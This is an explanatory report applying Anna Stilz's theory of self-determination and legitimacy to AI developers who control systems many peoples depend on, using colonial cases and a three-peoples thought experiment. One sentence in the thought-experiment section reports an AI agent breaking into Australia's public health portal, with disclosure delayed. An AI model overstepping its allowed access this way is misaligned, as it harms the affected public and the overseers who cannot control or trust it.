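# Collective Self-Determination and the Legitimacy of Stewards of Advanced AI

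## What is the question, and what do its main terms mean?

A people is collectively self-determining when it makes and sustains the institutions that govern it. Here, a people is a group whose members willingly cooperate in political institutions, whether or not they share a language or culture. Under international law, all peoples have a right to self-determination, and political philosophers appeal to it to explain why colonial rule was wrong even where a colonial government governed tolerably well. A company, state or international body may come to control advanced AI that several peoples depend on, and may claim to use that control for their good. This report calls such a body a steward. The question is whether a steward can govern well and still have no right to govern. If it can, it may wrong the peoples who depend on it even while leaving all of them better off.

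The philosophical argument comes mostly from the debate about empire. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, the political theorist Anna Stilz (2015) asks why morality required the colonial powers to give up their colonies. She argues that the wrong lay in the continuing political relationship between the ruling country and the colony, however it had begun. She does not base her answer on the colonies having been taken by force, because nearly every existing state rests partly on conquest and she does not think all of it must now be undone. Languedoc became French by conquest in the thirteenth century, for example, and the American Southwest changed hands by war in 1848. Stilz does not write about AI, so applying her argument to a steward is an inference. It matters whether she is right because a steward may win its position without violence, by building the best system and selling it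 cheaply. Such a steward would escape the objection to empire if the wrong lay only in empire's violent beginnings, but might not if the wrong lay in the relationship.

### Power, justice and legitimacy

Power is the ability to determine what happens to people. Whoever can switch off a city's electricity has power over the city, whether or not anyone there approves. Justice concerns how people fare under that power and how the powerful treat them. Its minimum is basic justice, the protection of fundamental rights such as security, subsistence and freedom of thought. Legitimacy is the moral right to rule, which a ruler can lack even when his orders are sensible.

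Someone can use power fairly without having a right to it. Suppose a retired accountant gets hold of her neighbor's banking passwords and starts to manage his money. She pays his bills on time, takes no fee and earns him a better return than he ever did. He can still tell her to stop, and she can't answer him by pointing to the healthy balance, because the money was his to manage.

Philosophers disagree about whether states are like the accountant. Allen Buchanan, whose view Stilz describes and disputes, ties legitimacy closely to justice. He holds that a state may exercise political power if it does a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under it and respects those rights in doing so. These rights include life, personal security, subsistence, due process and freedom of expression. Democracy is not always among them, so an undemocratic state can be legitimate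 where democracy is infeasible or would endanger other rights. A group has no claim to leave a legitimate state, since Buchanan sees self-determination as a remedy against governments that persist in serious injustice.

Stilz objects that a sufficiently reformed empire would also pass Buchanan's test. The United States occupied the Philippines in the name of "the well-being, prosperity, and the happiness of the Philippine people". If it had delivered all three, it would have been as legitimate on Buchanan's test as a home government with the same record, but Stilz thinks the subject people would still have had a complaint. In her view, people are both "takers" of their institutions, with an interest in good government, and "makers", with an interest in creating those institutions together. Her own account of legitimacy therefore requires both basic justice and the population's willing support.

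She concedes that a committed opponent can still deny that benevolent colonialism is wrong. Her case then rests on a judgment she expects most people to share, which is some evidence but not proof. Anyone who isn't persuaded by the Philippine example will have little reason to worry about a just steward either.

### The natural duty of justice

The accountant's neighbor can look after his own money, but political life is different in a way that gives an unchosen ruler a serious defense. Many philosophers, following John Rawls, hold that everyone has a natural duty of justice, a duty to support just institutions. It is "natural" because it doesn't depend on a promise or contract. They reason that people cannot secure one another's rights separately, since property, right of way and fair trials all require common rules and someone to enforce them. If each person could stand aside until asked,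 nobody's rights would be safe. The duty also explains why the residents of a decent state ought to pay its taxes and obey its courts, as most people think they should. Consent cannot explain this, because hardly anyone agreed to the state they were born in. On this view, if a steward's arrangements are just, the peoples living under them owe it their support even if they never voted for it or agreed to it.

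None of the sources behind this argument was written with AI in mind, but the argument extends easily from states to stewards. Requiring that a steward gained its power legitimately would not block this extension, since few states could meet that requirement either. The argument's weakness is that a duty not to wreck a just arrangement does not by itself give anyone the right to run it. If a steward's AI keeps the power on in hospitals, a citizen has excellent reason not to sabotage it, but she would have the same reason if thieves were running the generators.

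The duty also does not settle which just institution should rule when several could. If a people could run the same systems just as fairly, it would satisfy the duty equally well by running them itself. The steward's argument is therefore strongest where nobody else can do the work. Even there, it is an open question whether the duty gives the steward a right to rule or only a reason for everyone not to interfere until something better is available.

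### The legal right of peoples

The opposing claim has been part of international law since 1945. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had declared in the Atlantic Charter of 1941 that they respected the right of all peoples to choose their form of government. The founders of the United Nations wrote the idea into the UN Charter, where Article 1(2) commits the organization to developing friendly relations among nations based on "respect for the principle of equal rights and self ...".

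In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two human rights covenants with the same first article, the *International Covenant on Economic Social Cultural Rights* and one on civil and political rights. The article begins, "All peoples have the right of self-determination". This right entitles them to "freely determine their political status" and to choose their own path in economic, social and cultural matters. The article also lets peoples dispose of their natural wealth and resources for their own ends, and it forbids depriving any people of its means of subsistence.

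As worded, the right belongs to all peoples, whether their rulers treat them well or badly. That fits Stilz's view better than Buchanan's. But Stilz lists some of the questions the drafters left open: who counts as the "self", whether self-determination requires democracy, how it fits with the territorial integrity of existing states, and whether minorities inside a state hold the right or only overseas dependencies do. The right was most firmly established for colonies. The international lawyer Antonio Cassese, whom she quotes, wrote that people relied on it as "a legal entitlement to decolonization".

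The covenants also bind only the states that joined them, so they do not bind a steward that is a company. A people whose power grid depends on a private developer's AI could press its claim against its own government or the developer's, but it could not hold the developer itself to Article 1. Even where the law applies, states' agreement to recognize the right does not answer the moral question of what a well-treated people loses when someone else exercises that right.

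### Who controls advanced AI in late 2026

In early December 2026 a few companies, most of them American, control the most capable AI systems. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Alibaba all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Customers use these models on the developers' terms and cannot download any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI also hold unreleased models that some of their own employees consider too unsafe to release, according to Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). The main agreements on AI also have few parties. On 29 September President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The United States and China agreed that month to hold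 a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November their presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Qatar and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). On 4 December King Charles III presented principles that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to develop, which do not prescribe any system of regulation (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

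Most of the world's governments signed none of these agreements. The White House accord also leaves the firms answerable mainly to themselves, since no public authority receives the auditors' reports, as Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, a commentary critical of the accord. The governments of China, India and the United States, which together rule more than a third of the world's population, each took part in at least one agreement, so we can't assume that most people's governments were absent. But those governments were settling supply chains, military safeguards and channels for talking. None of the agreements involved asking a people whether it accepts the control that a particular developer has over systems it relies on. Britain hopes to get a global agreement on AI through the G20, the group of major economies, by November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's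 *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

The complaint about consent is already common. In a February 2026 column for the South African Daily Maverick, Steven Boykey Sidley quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Sidley himself thinks the public has a legitimate claim on how anyone governs a system that shapes billions of lives. He would put the matter to a vote, though he admits he has no idea what the ballot should ask.

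His difficulty is real. The ballot would have to ask for authorization, an act by which a people gives another body the right to decide for it on stated terms, so somebody would first have to draw up the terms. Somebody would also have to decide who votes with whom. Harris counts eight billion individuals, whereas the covenants give the right of self-determination to peoples. As Stilz observes, a person's right to a vote does not determine the group in which that vote should count.

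### One steward and three peoples

In a simplified case, one steward's AI runs the power supply, disease surveillance and cyber defense of three peoples.

| People | Adults | Institutions | Dealings with the steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | Democratic legislature | The legislature never voted on the arrangement |
| B | 5 million | Unelected government | The government signed a contract |
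| C | 0.4 million | Its own council, inside A's borders | None of its own |

The steward protects everyone's basic rights and shares the benefits fairly. It can change the system's rules on its own. Nobody offers a substitute, and none of the three peoples could build one. The case leaves open whether running such systems amounts to governing.

The case deliberately favors the steward by stipulating that it treats the peoples justly. Real developers have a more mixed record. Görgen recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June 2026, and that the company learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. The stipulation rules out the usual complaints of neglect, exploitation and unfair shares, so any remaining objection must concern the steward's authority. Because the steward has no substitute, the argument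 from the natural duty of justice is at its strongest here. The steward's power to change the rules unilaterally counts against its authority, because the peoples are then treated well only as long as the steward chooses.

A has the means to say yes or no, but nobody asked it. Even Buchanan might object here. As Stilz notes, he thinks that where a society has the means of democratic authorization, its government must use them to be fully legitimate. He was writing about states and their own citizens, so applying his view to an outside steward is again an inference.

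B's rulers agreed to the contract. If they had no right to speak for the population, the contract may bind them but leave the people of B in the same position as the people of A. A defender of the steward could answer that states regularly sign treaties with unelected governments and expect successor governments to honor them. That practice keeps relations between states stable, but it doesn't show that the population agreed to anything.

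C is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose A's legislature finally votes to approve the arrangement. Formally, the approval covers everyone inside A's borders, including C, although nobody consulted C's own council. Replacing the legislative votes with a single referendum of all the adults who depend on the system wouldn't help, because A's voters would outnumber those of B and C together by about eleven to one. The steward could win by a landslide even if both smaller peoples voted solidly against it.

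## What gives a government the right to rule, on Anna Stilz's account?

A landslide like that would not settle the question for Stilz, because she thinks a majority cannot decide for a people that never agreed to form one electorate with it. She reaches this view by comparing three explanations of why colonial powers had a moral duty to leave. On the instrumentalist view, subject peoples had a claim to self-determination because their rulers governed them unjustly, and on the democratic view, because they lacked democratic representation. Stilz defends an associative view, on which the claim arose because subject peoples could not affirm the institutions their rulers imposed. People affirm an institution, in her sense, when they willingly support it as a joint project they take part in.

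Most real colonies were unjust, undemocratic and hated all at once, so their history alone can't show which of these made colonial rule wrong. Stilz therefore asks what objection would remain if a colonial ruler fixed one of these problems, then another.

### A ruler who governs well

The instrumentalist view is most convincing when applied to the worst regimes. King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his private property until 1908. His officials forced men to collect wild rubber by holding their families hostage until the men met their quotas. Up to half the inhabitants had died by the time his rule ended. Explaining why his rule had to end doesn't require a theory of self-determination.

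Some colonial reformers, though, only wanted to improve colonial rule. Stilz quotes a French critic of forced labor who, in 1934, accepted the justice of colonization in general and therefore wished to purify it "of all that soils it". If such reformers had got everything they asked for, an instrumentalist would have had no objection left to colonial rule, as with the well-run occupation of the Philippines.

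On Allen Buchanan's version of the view, a government is not legitimate if it came into being by destroying or displacing a legitimate state through a serious injustice. Stilz doubts that this rule covers the colonies. Many precolonial peoples had sophisticated governments, but these were not states that met Buchanan's standard for protecting rights. The colonial powers also took all their colonies before 1945, the cut-off date he suggests for such grievances. And she finds nothing in his account of human rights that explains the rule. A steward that rose to power by selling a good product would not break the rule anyway, since it would have displaced no government.

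### A ruler who gives everyone the vote

The democratic view doesn't depend on how well the ruler governs. It is debatable whether an independent India would have protected human rights better in the 1890s than Britain did, but the democrat doesn't need to answer that question. Indians sat on some local and provincial councils, but without a nationwide democratic legislature they had no real part in making the laws they lived under. This is usually said to wrong them because denying people a vote marks them as inferior, or suggests that their interests count for less.

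If that is the whole complaint, a colonial power can answer it by giving its subjects the vote. Stilz tests this with a case she calls *Political Incorporation*. Suppose that in 2011, instead of backing the Libyan revolution, France had overthrown Muammar Qaddafi, occupied Libya and annexed it, much as it annexed Algeria in 1830. Suppose too that France then governed Libya justly and gave Libyans the same rights as its other citizens, including the right to vote. Stilz believes the annexation would still be wrong.

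The democratic view does not easily explain why. Qaddafi's Libya was not a democracy, so on that view it had no right of self-determination for France to violate, and the atrocities he threatened arguably gave outsiders a right to intervene. Each Libyan did have a personal right to a say in the decisions that governed him, and France has now granted him that say. A democrat who cares only about that right should be indifferent between an independent, democratic Libya and a democratic Franco-Libya, though Libyans themselves might not be.

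Stilz adds a referendum to rule out the answer that the annexation itself was undemocratic, whatever came after it. Just before the annexation, everyone in France and Libya votes on it together, and a majority consisting almost entirely of metropolitan French approves. On her figures, Libyans are about one in twelve of the combined population, roughly the share that B and C together have among the adults who depend on the steward. Every Libyan could vote no and still lose, even though everyone had a vote. If the annexation remains objectionable, Stilz argues, the reason must be that Libya had no separate say, which is a claim on behalf of a group. A democrat could insist that only Libyans should have voted, but that assumes Libyans are the right group to ask, which no individual's right to vote can establish.

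Stilz doesn't think Libyans lose much just because each of their votes now competes with 72 million others instead of 6 million. One person's chance of deciding a national vote is tiny in both Libya and Franco-Libya, and it would be no smaller in Franco-Libya than it is in Germany or the United States.

In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz later moved the case to Germany in 1945. She imagines that the Allies have occupied the country through a just use of force, and that the United States annexes its zone as a new state of the union after a joint vote in which Germans and Americans have equal votes and the Americans outvote the Germans. Stilz thinks the annexation would be illegitimate, even though the invasion was just and so can't be the source of the wrong.

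Two historical examples are less clear-cut. Ireland elected members to the British House of Commons from the Act of Union in 1801 until independence in 1922, and in the 1950s France gave all adults in Algeria full citizenship and the vote. Stilz grants that both peoples still had serious grievances, but she thinks the political process had arguably begun to address them. Popular opinion still saw Irish and Algerian independence as just causes. These examples are weaker evidence than the invented ones, since a democrat can reply that people in Ireland or Algeria never had much equality beyond what the law formally granted. The invented cases avoid that objection, but they rely on the reader's intuition.

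### How citizens make a state by sustaining it

Instrumentalists see citizens only as takers of institutions. Democratic theorists recognize that citizens are makers too, but suppose that they make institutions by voting, and one vote contributes very little in a large state. Stilz imagines a big group of friends at dinner who decide by majority vote what each person will eat. Each diner would have more control over her own life if she ordered for herself. So if governing oneself meant controlling the outcome, no citizen of a large democracy would govern herself.

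In the 2015 paper, Stilz explains what makes people a group by using the philosopher Christopher Kutz's theory of joint action. On his theory, people act together when they have participatory intentions, meaning that each intends her own action as part of what the group is doing. For example, two strangers might push a stalled car together. Neither believes she can move it alone, and neither would bother if the other walked off. Each knows this about the other, and they adjust their efforts to fit. They form a group for as long as they push, without voting or learning each other's names.

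Stilz thinks a state is the same sort of activity on a larger scale. Its legislature, courts and police work only because ordinary people do their parts by paying taxes, obeying most laws without supervision, and giving evidence in court when asked. Even ownership depends on this cooperation, since a bicycle belongs to someone in any useful sense only if other people generally recognize her right to it. Citizens don't have to want every policy their state adopts, but they do have to understand that their contributions help sustain a common scheme of law, including its power to coerce other people.

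They don't have to be enthusiasts either. Stilz says she skips college-wide faculty meetings and could not name all the deans of her university. But she plays her part there willingly, and would be upset if it merged with another university, even if her terms of employment stayed the same. She also prefers that her department choose its own new colleagues, although she often disagrees with the choice. If the dean overruled the department, she would feel disrespected even if he appointed the candidate she had wanted. A steward is in something like the dean's position. Even if it reaches the decision that a people would have reached, or a better one, the people may still object that the decision was theirs to make.

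The comparison between a state and a university department has an important limit, because a professor can resign, whereas a state threatens its citizens with prison. Some of what looks like willing cooperation with a state may therefore be fear, and Stilz needs a way to tell the two apart.

### Which support counts

Stilz argues that a state has a claim to rule a population when it meets two conditions. The first is minimal justice, her earlier name for basic justice, which makes the citizens' cooperation reasonable to value. The second is subjective legitimacy, which requires that citizens "by and large" actually affirm their cooperation under those circumstances. It isn't enough that they have good reason to affirm it, or that they would affirm it if they thought harder.

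That insistence on what people actually want has drawn criticism. In *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021), the philosopher Michael Blake argues that Stilz gives inconsistent weight to people's desire not to do politics with a particular group. She gives it great weight in disputes over secession. Stilz has replied that only the wills of people who cooperate politically carry this weight, because such people have a claim against alien rule. The reply limits whose desires matter, but it leaves her with the difficult task of saying who the cooperators are.

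What people affirm matters as well. The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which is satisfaction with what a government delivers, from diffuse support, which is goodwill toward the underlying system that survives decisions people dislike. *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, an unsigned paper with a related theory, uses his distinction to identify the kind of support that can give a state authority. Nobody in this debate has applied that standard to AI, but by it, people who are delighted with the cheap and reliable electricity a steward provides have given it only specific support. They could all be satisfied with the service without regarding the steward's rule as partly their own doing.

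Affirmation must also be free. For Stilz, support that comes from fear or indoctrination carries no moral weight, so minimal justice is a condition of affirmation as well as a good in its own right. People need security, enough to live on, and the freedoms of conscience, speech and association before their support reflects what they think. The political theorist Michael Walzer is more permissive. He thinks outsiders should presume that a community and its government fit each other, even if the government is highly oppressive, as long as it does not massacre, enslave or expel large numbers of people. Stilz presumes this only if people form their opinions in adequate freedom and have some public way to express them.

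This condition could be hard for a steward to meet. If its AI also answered most of a people's questions and selected most of their news, it would be difficult to know whether the steward had earned their support or produced it through the AI, even if the AI never lied. Stilz does not discuss this case, but the concern follows from her reason for requiring free conditions.

Stilz does not require a legitimate government to be fully democratic. She regards the right to vote, form parties and run for office as a robust guarantee that people's affirmation of their government is authentic, but she thinks they can also authentically affirm an undemocratic government if they are free to form and express dissenting views. Her later essay gives the example of citizens who agree, after free discussion, that their monarch is wise and good at interpreting their shared commitments, and who leave daily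 decisions to him. They govern themselves as fully as voters do, provided that his decisions are reasonable elaborations of those commitments. They must also have some way to withdraw his authority. In a simple society the threat of rebellion might be enough, but a state with an army and a secret police needs a more dependable method, such as a procedure for amending the constitution. Stilz still thinks justice often requires equal votes, because they affirm citizens' equal status, so a government may be legitimate without being fully just.

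The lack of elections in People B therefore doesn't rule out that its government's contract with the steward expresses its citizens' will. The contract may do so if they freely support their government and have a workable way to replace it. Otherwise, it commits only the government.

### Why people care whose institutions they are

Stilz values affirmation for a practical reason and a deeper one. The practical reason is that people who support their institutions need little coercion. Colonial rulers met resistance with repression, and when they left, even the residents who had preferred their rule benefited from the end of the riots. Social peace requires the cooperation of a great many people, which is partly why a large group's discontent can be a reason to redraw a border, while one person's is not.

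This reason may carry less force against a steward. A colonial governor needed clerks, taxpayers and policemen from the population he ruled, but a company that uses AI to run a power grid from another continent may need very little from the people who use it. If it can keep order without their help, it doesn't need their goodwill. The practical argument assumes that unpopular rulers have trouble governing, and better automation could make that untrue.

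The deeper reason applies even when nothing goes wrong. People who freely sustain their institutions can see them as their common creation, and this is valuable in the same way as acting on one's own intentions instead of someone else's. Stilz contrasts such people with Albert Einstein, who reportedly felt no more attached to his state than a customer feels to his life insurance company. If an equally just colonial power took over the state, Einstein would lose nothing he valued, but citizens who think of the state as their joint project would lose a great deal.

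Her other example is a tourist in Brazil, who benefits from Brazilian law because without it she wouldn't know whose property was whose or which contracts were binding. But if Argentina annexed Brazil tomorrow, she could respect other people's rights just as well by following Argentine law. A Brazilian who values what he and his fellow citizens have built could not treat the two legal systems as interchangeable. He would have a complaint about the change that the tourist would not, even if the same courts gave them both the same protection.

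Most people may be closer to Einstein than Stilz supposes. Few citizens are active in politics, and some obey out of habit, self-interest or fear. She treats this as an empirical question. If most people took Einstein's attitude, a benevolent annexation would provoke no outcry, and the objection to a reformed and just empire would be much weaker. She expects most citizens would protest strongly. They probably would, but their protests would be ambiguous evidence, since they might doubt that the annexer would stay benevolent. Before recognizing a particular claim, she wants better evidence than indignation, such as repeated, well-supervised votes with high turnout and the same majority each time.

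### When support follows conquest

People can also come to affirm a government that was at first imposed on them. In 1893 a group of American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy and imprisoned the queen, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. A nationalist movement pressed for the monarchy's return in the early 1900s, and Stilz thinks there was a case for it then. Over the following decades the planters lost political power and discrimination against Hawaiians gradually eased. When the islands voted on statehood, 93 percent were in favor, by her figure. She concludes that any reason to restore Hawaii's independence had lapsed. In Ireland, by contrast, better government in the late nineteenth century didn't bring people to accept the union with Britain.

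Hawaii matters to Stilz's theory because it shows that a government that began by conquest can later gain the right to rule. It is less clear whether the case shows that Hawaiians came to affirm American rule. Stilz gives a single figure for everyone who voted. If many voters were settlers or their descendants, the result could have hidden a different opinion among Native Hawaiians, just as the combined referendum hid the opinion of the Libyans. By her own argument, she needs a separate count of Native Hawaiian votes, but she doesn't provide one.

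Late affirmation can help stewards as well as conquerors. A steward that nobody authorized in 2026 might win free and general support by 2050, which on Stilz's account would answer the complaint against it. She doesn't say how long a ruler may wait for people's support, or whether it may rule them in the meantime because it expects to win that support.

### From the paper to the book

In *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), Stilz turns from the end of empire to the larger question of why the world should consist of separate territorial states. She now gives three conditions for a state's right to rule a people and its territory: rightful occupancy, basic justice and collective self-determination.

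| | 2015 paper | 2019 book |
|---|---|---|
| Land | No separate condition | The population rightfully occupies the territory |
| Rights | Security, subsistence, freedom to form and express political opinions | Security, subsistence, core personal autonomy and freedom of thought and discussion, with respect for outsiders' rights as well |
| Support | Citizens "by and large" affirm their cooperation | The state represents the shared will of a significant majority of its rightful occupants |
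| Dissenters | Outside the two conditions | They must have no right to institutions of their own |

The simplest addition is occupancy, a person's right to live in a place, use it and stay there because her life is built around it. This right ties a government's claim to the people who belong on the land. Sergi Morales-Gálvez (2021) interviewed Stilz about the book in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, and she told him that a theory based only on just government cannot easily explain why a well-run state should stop at its own borders.

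In 2015 Stilz mentioned the natural duty of justice mainly to answer anarchists, but in the book all three conditions follow from it. She understands it as a duty to respect and protect each person's autonomy, meaning the ability to form commitments for reasons one finds good, revise them and live by them. People plan their lives around places, they need rights to carry out those plans, and they need a government that reflects their judgment instead of overriding it.

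Stilz speaks of a shared political will instead of affirming cooperation. This is less demanding than it sounds, because any of three kinds of shared will is enough. A people might share a will to enact particular laws, though modern societies seldom agree on so much. They may share a will to support certain institutions, such as a parliament or a constitution, or merely to live together under some common institutions while disagreeing about which. A Brazilian who wants to abolish the presidency still shares in Brazil's political will if he wants to settle the matter with other Brazilians and accepts the result in the meantime.

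The clause about dissenters matters most for a steward. Morales-Gálvez quotes the book's requirement that "those who dissent from this shared will lack any right to an institutional alternative". If a tenth of a population dissents and is entitled to a government of its own, the state fails the condition even when the other nine-tenths support it. In 2015 Stilz had dealt with alienated minorities separately, as groups that might gain a claim when a state failed to win them over, but the book makes their position part of the test. For the steward, this means that if people C, which has its own council inside A's borders, is entitled to govern itself, its dissent could defeat the claim that A's legislature authorized the arrangement for everyone.

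Stilz's three conditions don't require the ruler to be a conventional state, or that there be many rulers. Helder De Schutter (2021), in a review of *Territorial Sovereignty*, points out that her case against a world state depends on what people currently want. If humanity came to want a single political community, her argument for separate states would no longer hold. He regards this as a weakness in a defense of the states system, but it is useful for judging a steward because, on Stilz's theory, a steward is not illegitimate merely for being global. The steward lacks the peoples' will to have it govern them, but they could in principle come to want this.

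### Why a lone dissenter has no veto

No government has everyone's support, so if each dissenter could opt out of a government's authority, no government would have the right to rule. Stilz avoids this problem by treating affirmation as a good that exists when support is widespread, much as a language exists when enough people speak it, rather than as a form of individual consent. *Legitimacy as Affirmation* instead argues that a person who affirms a state gives it permission to rule her, and that she would contradict herself if she then resisted its rule. This explains why a supporter should obey, but it does much less to explain why the state may coerce her neighbor who never supported it.

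In the neighbor's case, Stilz relies on the natural duty of justice, which binds people whether or not they agree to it. An anarchist who refuses every feasible state is refusing to do what this duty requires, so his refusal doesn't count against the government. Stilz admits that this argument is controversial and doesn't fully defend it.

A dissenter who would accept a different state, such as a socialist living among people who don't share her politics, is harder to dismiss. Stilz's answer, as she told Morales-Gálvez, is that a government cannot define property, settle disputes, prevent violence or run transport policy house by house. The socialist has to live under the same law as her neighbors, so she must compromise. Stilz adds that people who reject their institutions only because they hold gravely unjust political values have no claim either, since self-determination rests on everyone's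 equal autonomy, a principle they don't accept.

None of this applies to a territorial group that has representative institutions and could govern itself justly. Others must weigh such a group's claim, although they may have to delay granting it if doing so would cause civil war or a similar disaster.

A steward could argue that the three peoples, like the scattered socialist, must put up with its rule because they have no feasible alternative, since none of them can build a substitute for its AI. But the socialist lacks an alternative because neighbors cannot live under separate legal systems, whereas A and B already have governments and C has a council. The three peoples lack the technology to replace the steward's system, but they have institutions that could decide how it should operate. If a people could set the rules for the system while the steward's engineers kept it running, it would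 have an institutional alternative in Stilz's sense without building anything. If the steward's control of the system cannot be divided in that way, the comparison with the lone dissenter becomes much harder to resist.

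## Who counts as a people, and why does living in a place matter?

C differs from the scattered socialist mainly in geography. The socialist's allies live all over the country among people who disagree with them, whereas C's members live next to one another, in a region where their council could make rules for everyone. On Stilz's theory, where people live affects whether anyone may move them, whose support a government needs, and which minorities may govern themselves. She starts from a right she calls occupancy.

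### What an occupancy right allows

In the Public Ethics Radio interview *Anna Stilz on Occupancy Rights* (2013), Stilz describes three kinds of right over the same house. The owner may rent the house out or paint it any color she likes. The state of New Jersey may make laws, including property laws, that limit what she does with it. Under the third right, occupancy, people who own nothing there, such as children and the homeless, may go on living in the area and using it for their social, cultural and economic practices. Others violate a person's occupancy right if they remove her, prevent her from returning, or interfere with her use of the place so badly that they undermine the life she leads there.

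Stilz came to this view by thinking about episodes such as the removal of the Cherokee from Georgia to Oklahoma. She was struck that removal destroyed the lives people had built. She therefore grounds the right in "located life plans", the projects and relationships that are fundamental to people's lives and depend on where they live. These include their work, the church or club they belong to, their ties to family and friends, and sometimes an attachment to one spot, such as the lake where the Taos Pueblo worship.

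Some of these plans depend more on a particular location than others. A dairy farmer could move her farm, though only to another region with good grass. But she couldn't take her neighbors and cousins with her, and the Taos Pueblo can't move Blue Lake. As the philosopher Clare Heyward explains in *Territory, self-determination, and climate change* (2020), Stilz holds that work and membership need a certain type of place, while personal relationships and attachment to a locality need a specific one. So a government that gives evicted people equally good land elsewhere makes up for only part of what they lose.

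Wanting a place isn't enough to give a people a claim to it. Many Serbs identify deeply with Kosovo because of a famous battle there in 1389. Stilz doubts that this gives the Serbian people a claim to reoccupy it, because most Serbs have built their lives in Serbia.

Occupancy is a right to use land, and it is much narrower than ownership. It doesn't necessarily entitle people to the income from the land or the oil underneath it, and it doesn't let them exclude others at will. If two groups with incompatible ways of life have to share a territory, Stilz thinks both must make concessions so that each can keep its core practices.

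### Why old titles don't decide who may stay

On Stilz's account, people can have a right to live on land that was once stolen or conquered. Otherwise, almost nobody would have a right to live anywhere. A person born in a town that her great-grandparents helped to seize has done nothing wrong, and once she has built a life there she has a claim to stay.

For the same reason, descendants don't automatically inherit the right. Stilz imagines an American descended from the Huguenots, the French Protestants whom Louis XIV drove out. The American's work, friendships and commitments don't depend on France, so it is hard to see what interest a right to live there would protect. Similarly, Stilz concludes that the grandchildren of Germans who had to leave Eastern Europe after the Second World War may have claims to compensation for lost property, but not to return.

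She thinks a claim does last when descendants still lack a decent place to live. Her example is the third generation of Palestinians in refugee camps. In her view, Israel has a special responsibility toward them because the expulsion of their grandparents in 1948 contributed to their situation. She says Israel could meet this responsibility by allowing them to return or by resettling them with compensation.

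Stilz's interviewer, Christian Barry, points out that a conqueror who expects his grandchildren to acquire a right to stay has a reason to expel people now and wait. Stilz replies that the people he expels almost always keep a right to return, and that the first settlers almost always have a duty to leave. Even settlers with an excuse, such as the convicts Britain shipped to Australia, often have this duty. Refugees with nowhere else to go may stay, but they must share the land with the people already there. Her reply makes conquest less attractive, but a patient conqueror's descendants could still eventually acquire a right to stay.

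A steward probably couldn't gain a claim by waiting in the same way, even if hospitals, farms and whole towns came to rely on its system over twenty years. Stilz doesn't discuss this, but her account suggests that only the residents would gain a claim. Their lives would depend on the system, so the steward could wrong them by withdrawing it abruptly. The steward has no life plan, and it can't acquire an occupancy right by being useful.

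### Whose support counts, and where

Occupancy determines who counts toward the majority that a territory's government needs. Only people who rightfully live there count, so the French voters in the Libyan case don't count in Libya. But occupancy doesn't determine who should govern the territory. When Morales-Gálvez asked Stilz whether the European Union could protect occupancy rights as well as a sovereign state could, she agreed that a variety of regimes could do it. Stilz also uses occupancy to define the territory itself. Where the lives of people who cooperate politically overlap densely, they have what she calls a "core" territory, which should guide where borders are drawn.

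This makes it hard for a government to rig who counts as the people. Suppose a government expels the tenth of its population that opposes it and then wins a vote unanimously. The exiles keep their right to return, so they are still among the people whose support the government needs. Moving loyal settlers into their houses before the vote wouldn't help, because people who knowingly displace others aren't rightful occupants. Stilz doesn't discuss these two cases, but both conclusions follow from her account.

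### How residents become a people

Living close together doesn't make residents a people, however. The political theorist David Miller argues in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination* that anyone who says Mozambique's residents had a right to run their own territory has already assumed that it was a separate territory and not a district of Portugal. The sea between them didn't make it separate, because by that reasoning Athens would have no right to govern Crete.

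Stilz once held that states create peoples, though she has since changed her mind. On that view, Canadians became a people by working out their own institutions over time, so if the United States annexed Canada, it would override something they had made together. Miller objects that this favors groups that already have a state. Quebecers, Catalans and Scots each have long experience of cooperating among themselves, and nobody seriously expects an independent Scotland to collapse into infighting.

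In later work Stilz dropped the requirement of a state, so to be a people, a group's members need only be willing to govern themselves together. To claim self-government, they must also be able to organize across a continuous territory, because property law and zoning have to apply to everyone in an area. They need representative practices, such as a council or an assembly, through which they already act together. And they must be capable of basic justice, since a group that would persecute its minorities has no right to rule them.

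Stilz thinks groups can identify themselves, without outside certification, by setting up representative bodies that press for self-government, and that the state must then attend to their claims.

### When a minority may govern itself

Stilz told Morales-Gálvez that a minority within an existing state has a claim to govern itself if it has been unable "over a significant period" to affirm its participation in that state, so anger over one election is not enough. The minority must also have territorial, representative practices that its members can support more willingly, and the capacity to build minimally just institutions on those practices.

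The remedy is usually autonomy within the state. If a bare majority in a region wants independence and a large group wants to stay, a federal arrangement can partly satisfy both groups. Stilz accepts secession more readily where the minority has also suffered injustice, or where nearly everyone in the territory wants it, war is unlikely and both resulting states could function. She wants international law to recognize a qualified right to autonomy, but not a right to secede unilaterally.

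Stilz's model is the UN declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples, which gives them a right to "autonomy or self-government in matters relating to their internal and local affairs". She would extend this right to other alienated minorities. In her view, a central government shouldn't be free to take autonomy back, and one that keeps refusing it without good reason should face international penalties. Other states could, for example, make membership in international organizations conditional on granting autonomy.

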